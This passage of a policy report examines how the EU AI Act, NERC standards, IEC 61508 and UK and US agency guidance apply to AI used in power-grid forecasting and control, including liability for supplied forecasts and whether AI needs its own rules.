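The provider is the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name. It has to manage risks throughout the system's life and check that the training data suit the system's purpose. It must keep a technical file that describes the design, the data, the tests and the known limits. It also has to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, state the system's accuracy in the instructions and build in automatic logging. For infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector.

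A grid company that uses the system is a "deployer" under the Act. It must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the AI, and check that any input data it controls suit the task. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

Both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the Iberian blackout investigation took longer than that, running from April 2025 into 2026. The Act sets no numerical level of reliability, so a provider could choose 99 percent accuracy as its threshold. That is a low standard for five-minute control, as the shadow-mode example showed.

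These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council of the European Union (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems and attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned harmonised standards, on quality management, has appeared. The start date no longer depends on the remaining standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

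The new requirements generally don't apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the provider later makes a significant change to the design. For example, a provider that sells the first unit of a controller in November 2027 can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them. This could matter for AI that companies retrain every few months, because it is not obvious when retraining counts as a significant change.

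### Rules that judge the grid's performance

In the United States, NERC writes reliability standards and the federal regulator FERC approves them, which makes them mandatory. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards apply to companies that run the bulk power system, whether a person, a fixed formula or a neural network makes a given decision.

The balancing standards use the area control error explained earlier. An operator must keep a measure of its control performance above a set level over 12 months, and must not let the error stay outside its limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. After suddenly losing a large plant, it generally has 15 minutes to restore the balance. Other standards require a study of the next day's operation, an assessment of current conditions at least every 30 minutes, and certified operators. Control rooms must also have a monitor that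 warns staff if the alarm software fails, a safeguard that FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003.

One standard written after the Texas freeze requires operators to have a method for forecasting demand, generation and reserve needs hour by hour for five days in extreme cold. The method must include a weather forecast, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy and does not require evidence of how the forecast performed in past cold spells.

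Performance standards suit AI in that a regulator can enforce them without understanding the model. But meeting them is weak evidence that a new model is reliable, because an operator can meet them throughout a mild year with a model whose forecasts would fail in a record cold spell.

NERC's security standards deal with the software in more detail. They cover a computer system if its failure or misuse could harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. Dispatch software would normally meet this test, but a weather service that affects only the next day's plans probably would not. Operators have to control access to covered systems, record their configuration, manage changes and plan for supplier risks. They cannot exclude a system because of redundancy, whereas under the EU draft a backup can affect whether AI counts as high-risk.

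A binding EU regulation from 2017 also applies to transmission operators, whatever technology they use. It requires them to hold enough reserve to cover past imbalances at least 99 percent of the time in each direction, based on at least a year of records. They must also cover the largest single failure they plan for. The remaining one percent is about 88 hours a year, over three times the 26 hours in the earlier reserve example. Past imbalances also reflect the forecasts used at the time, which is a problem for any operator that changes its weather model.

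### What agencies advise about AI

NERC has discussed AI in real-time operations but has not created a separate AI standard. Its white paper on the subject describes a surge of research and new products and an increasingly complex power system, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Energy Department, focus on AI's potential benefits for reliability. Neither document gives operators a test that a model must pass.

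The Energy Department's 2024 report, *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, covers failure more fully. It divides the risks into unintended failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI and compromised software supply chains. Unintended failures include poor extrapolation, which the record-weather tests examined. The report's list of hazards is useful for a safety case, but the report does not require utilities to prepare a safety case.

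*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The risks it names include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures. It advises companies to understand the risks, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe arrangements. This is close to the engineering advice in the previous section.

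Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has also chosen to issue guidance. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), now in its second version, covers governance, risk and staff competence. The May 2026 revision added a practice on making AI explainable in proportion to its use. Ofgem calls the guidance good practice and encourages companies to adopt it. A company that ignores it does not in itself break a rule, but must still meet its licence conditions.

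Ofgem has also held workshops with industry, where participants stressed that companies gain the benefits of AI only after showing that it meets safety and security expectations (*AI Reg Lab*, 2026). Later findings on investment decisions call for an auditable record of how AI produced its advice and how people used it. Ofgem adds that companies should not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if they cannot explain or challenge it. A planner using an AI climate model would find this test hard to meet, because the model's cold spells may be too mild for reasons nobody can trace.

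### Why learned models fit safety standards poorly

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a turbine before it spins too fast. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. The limit is ten times lower at each higher level.

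These rates mainly concern random hardware faults. Software does not wear out, so for software the standard relies on a disciplined development process. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, test every part and record every change. An inspector can then use these records to find out why a particular line of code exists.

A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "do not underestimate a cold front" to any one of them. Ordinary coverage tests check whether every part of the code has run, which reveals little about a network because nearly all of its calculations run on every input. Retraining can change its behaviour on all inputs at once. A network can also give a dangerous answer without any fault in its code or hardware. The 2010 edition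 recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels.

Operating experience is a poor substitute for this process. Under the shadow-mode formula, a company would need about 34 years without a dangerous failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the lowest level, and about 340 years to show that it meets the next.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, provides a way to decide where AI can be used. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs extra methods, and technology for which no known methods are enough. It also considers the AI's role, since AI that makes decisions inside a safety function needs much stronger evidence than AI that is fully separated and cannot interfere with that function.

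For a battery, this favours keeping the AI outside the protection system. The owner could let a neural network choose when to charge while conventional equipment, developed to IEC 61508, cuts the current if cells overheat. The owner would then not have to prove the network safe for that hazard. This does not help if the battery is empty at 6 p.m., because the protection equipment cannot restore the missing energy. The report sets no requirements, but the standards bodies have worked on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide them.

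### Who answers for a supplied forecast

The grid operator usually answers to the regulator for the consequences of a wrong forecast, even if it bought the forecast from a weather company. NERC can penalise an operator that breaks a balancing standard, but its standards do not bind the weather company. The operator can try to recover its losses under its contract with the company, but whether it succeeds and how much it recovers depend on what the company promised and on any cap on damages.

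Users of free public forecasts have even less recourse. The licence for ECMWF's open data excludes warranties. US law also gives government weather services some protection. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), fishermen died in a storm that the weather service had not forecast while a data buoy was out of order, and their families sued. An appeals court rejected the claim because the law protects the government's discretionary choices, including how it maintained the buoy.

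The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026, could apply to some suppliers. The rules do not treat information by itself as a product, which probably excludes a forecast that a person downloads and reads. But they do cover digital services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, and a live weather feed built into a battery controller looks similar. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so the rules would not cover an operator's emergency power or a factory's lost production.

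If the forecast is part of a high-risk AI system, Article 25 of the AI Act generally requires the forecast supplier to agree in writing to give the system's provider the necessary information and technical access. Other buyers have to negotiate these terms themselves. They should ask for advance notice of model changes, archived forecasts for backtests, and records of forecast errors during extreme weather. A buyer also needs to know which weather models the product is based on.

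Operators that share a forecast face a problem that better contracts cannot solve. If ten operators use the same model, each is responsible for its own reserve, and none can see how much spare power the other nine expect to import. None of the rules discussed here appears to make anyone responsible for the combined risk.

### Whether AI needs its own rules

British regulators and companies have generally preferred to rely on existing duties. After an initial review, Ofgem (2024) considered existing regulation adequate for AI but thought guidance would be useful. Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade body, thought even the voluntary guidance was too prescriptive. It wanted "should be" changed to "could be", and objected to an expectation that companies appoint an AI officer. The case for relying on existing duties is that an operator must maintain the electricity supply whatever tools it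 uses, and is already subject to licences, standards and fines. A separate AI law may also cover a harmless program because it uses a neural network but miss a dangerous one that does not.

EU lawmakers hold that AI creates risks of its own, and the Council of the European Union lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. The strongest argument for AI-specific rules in electricity is that operators need evidence about a new model before they switch to it. A fine after a blackout may encourage caution, but it cannot provide that evidence in time, and a good record in ordinary weather may not provide it either.

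That argument supports testing before use, but it does not show that the AI Act requires the right tests. As the Commission reads it, the Act does not cover most forecasts, and a weather model's errors would reach a grid mainly through forecasts. Regulators could close much of this gap by using existing grid codes to require operators to test any new forecasting system, whether or not it uses AI, on extreme events that were not used to develop it.

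SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026) reports that in June the energy regulator Ofgem asked companies how they make sure AI is safe in uses that include demand forecasting and system balancing. Ofgem will use the answers to help decide whether the sector needs more guidance.
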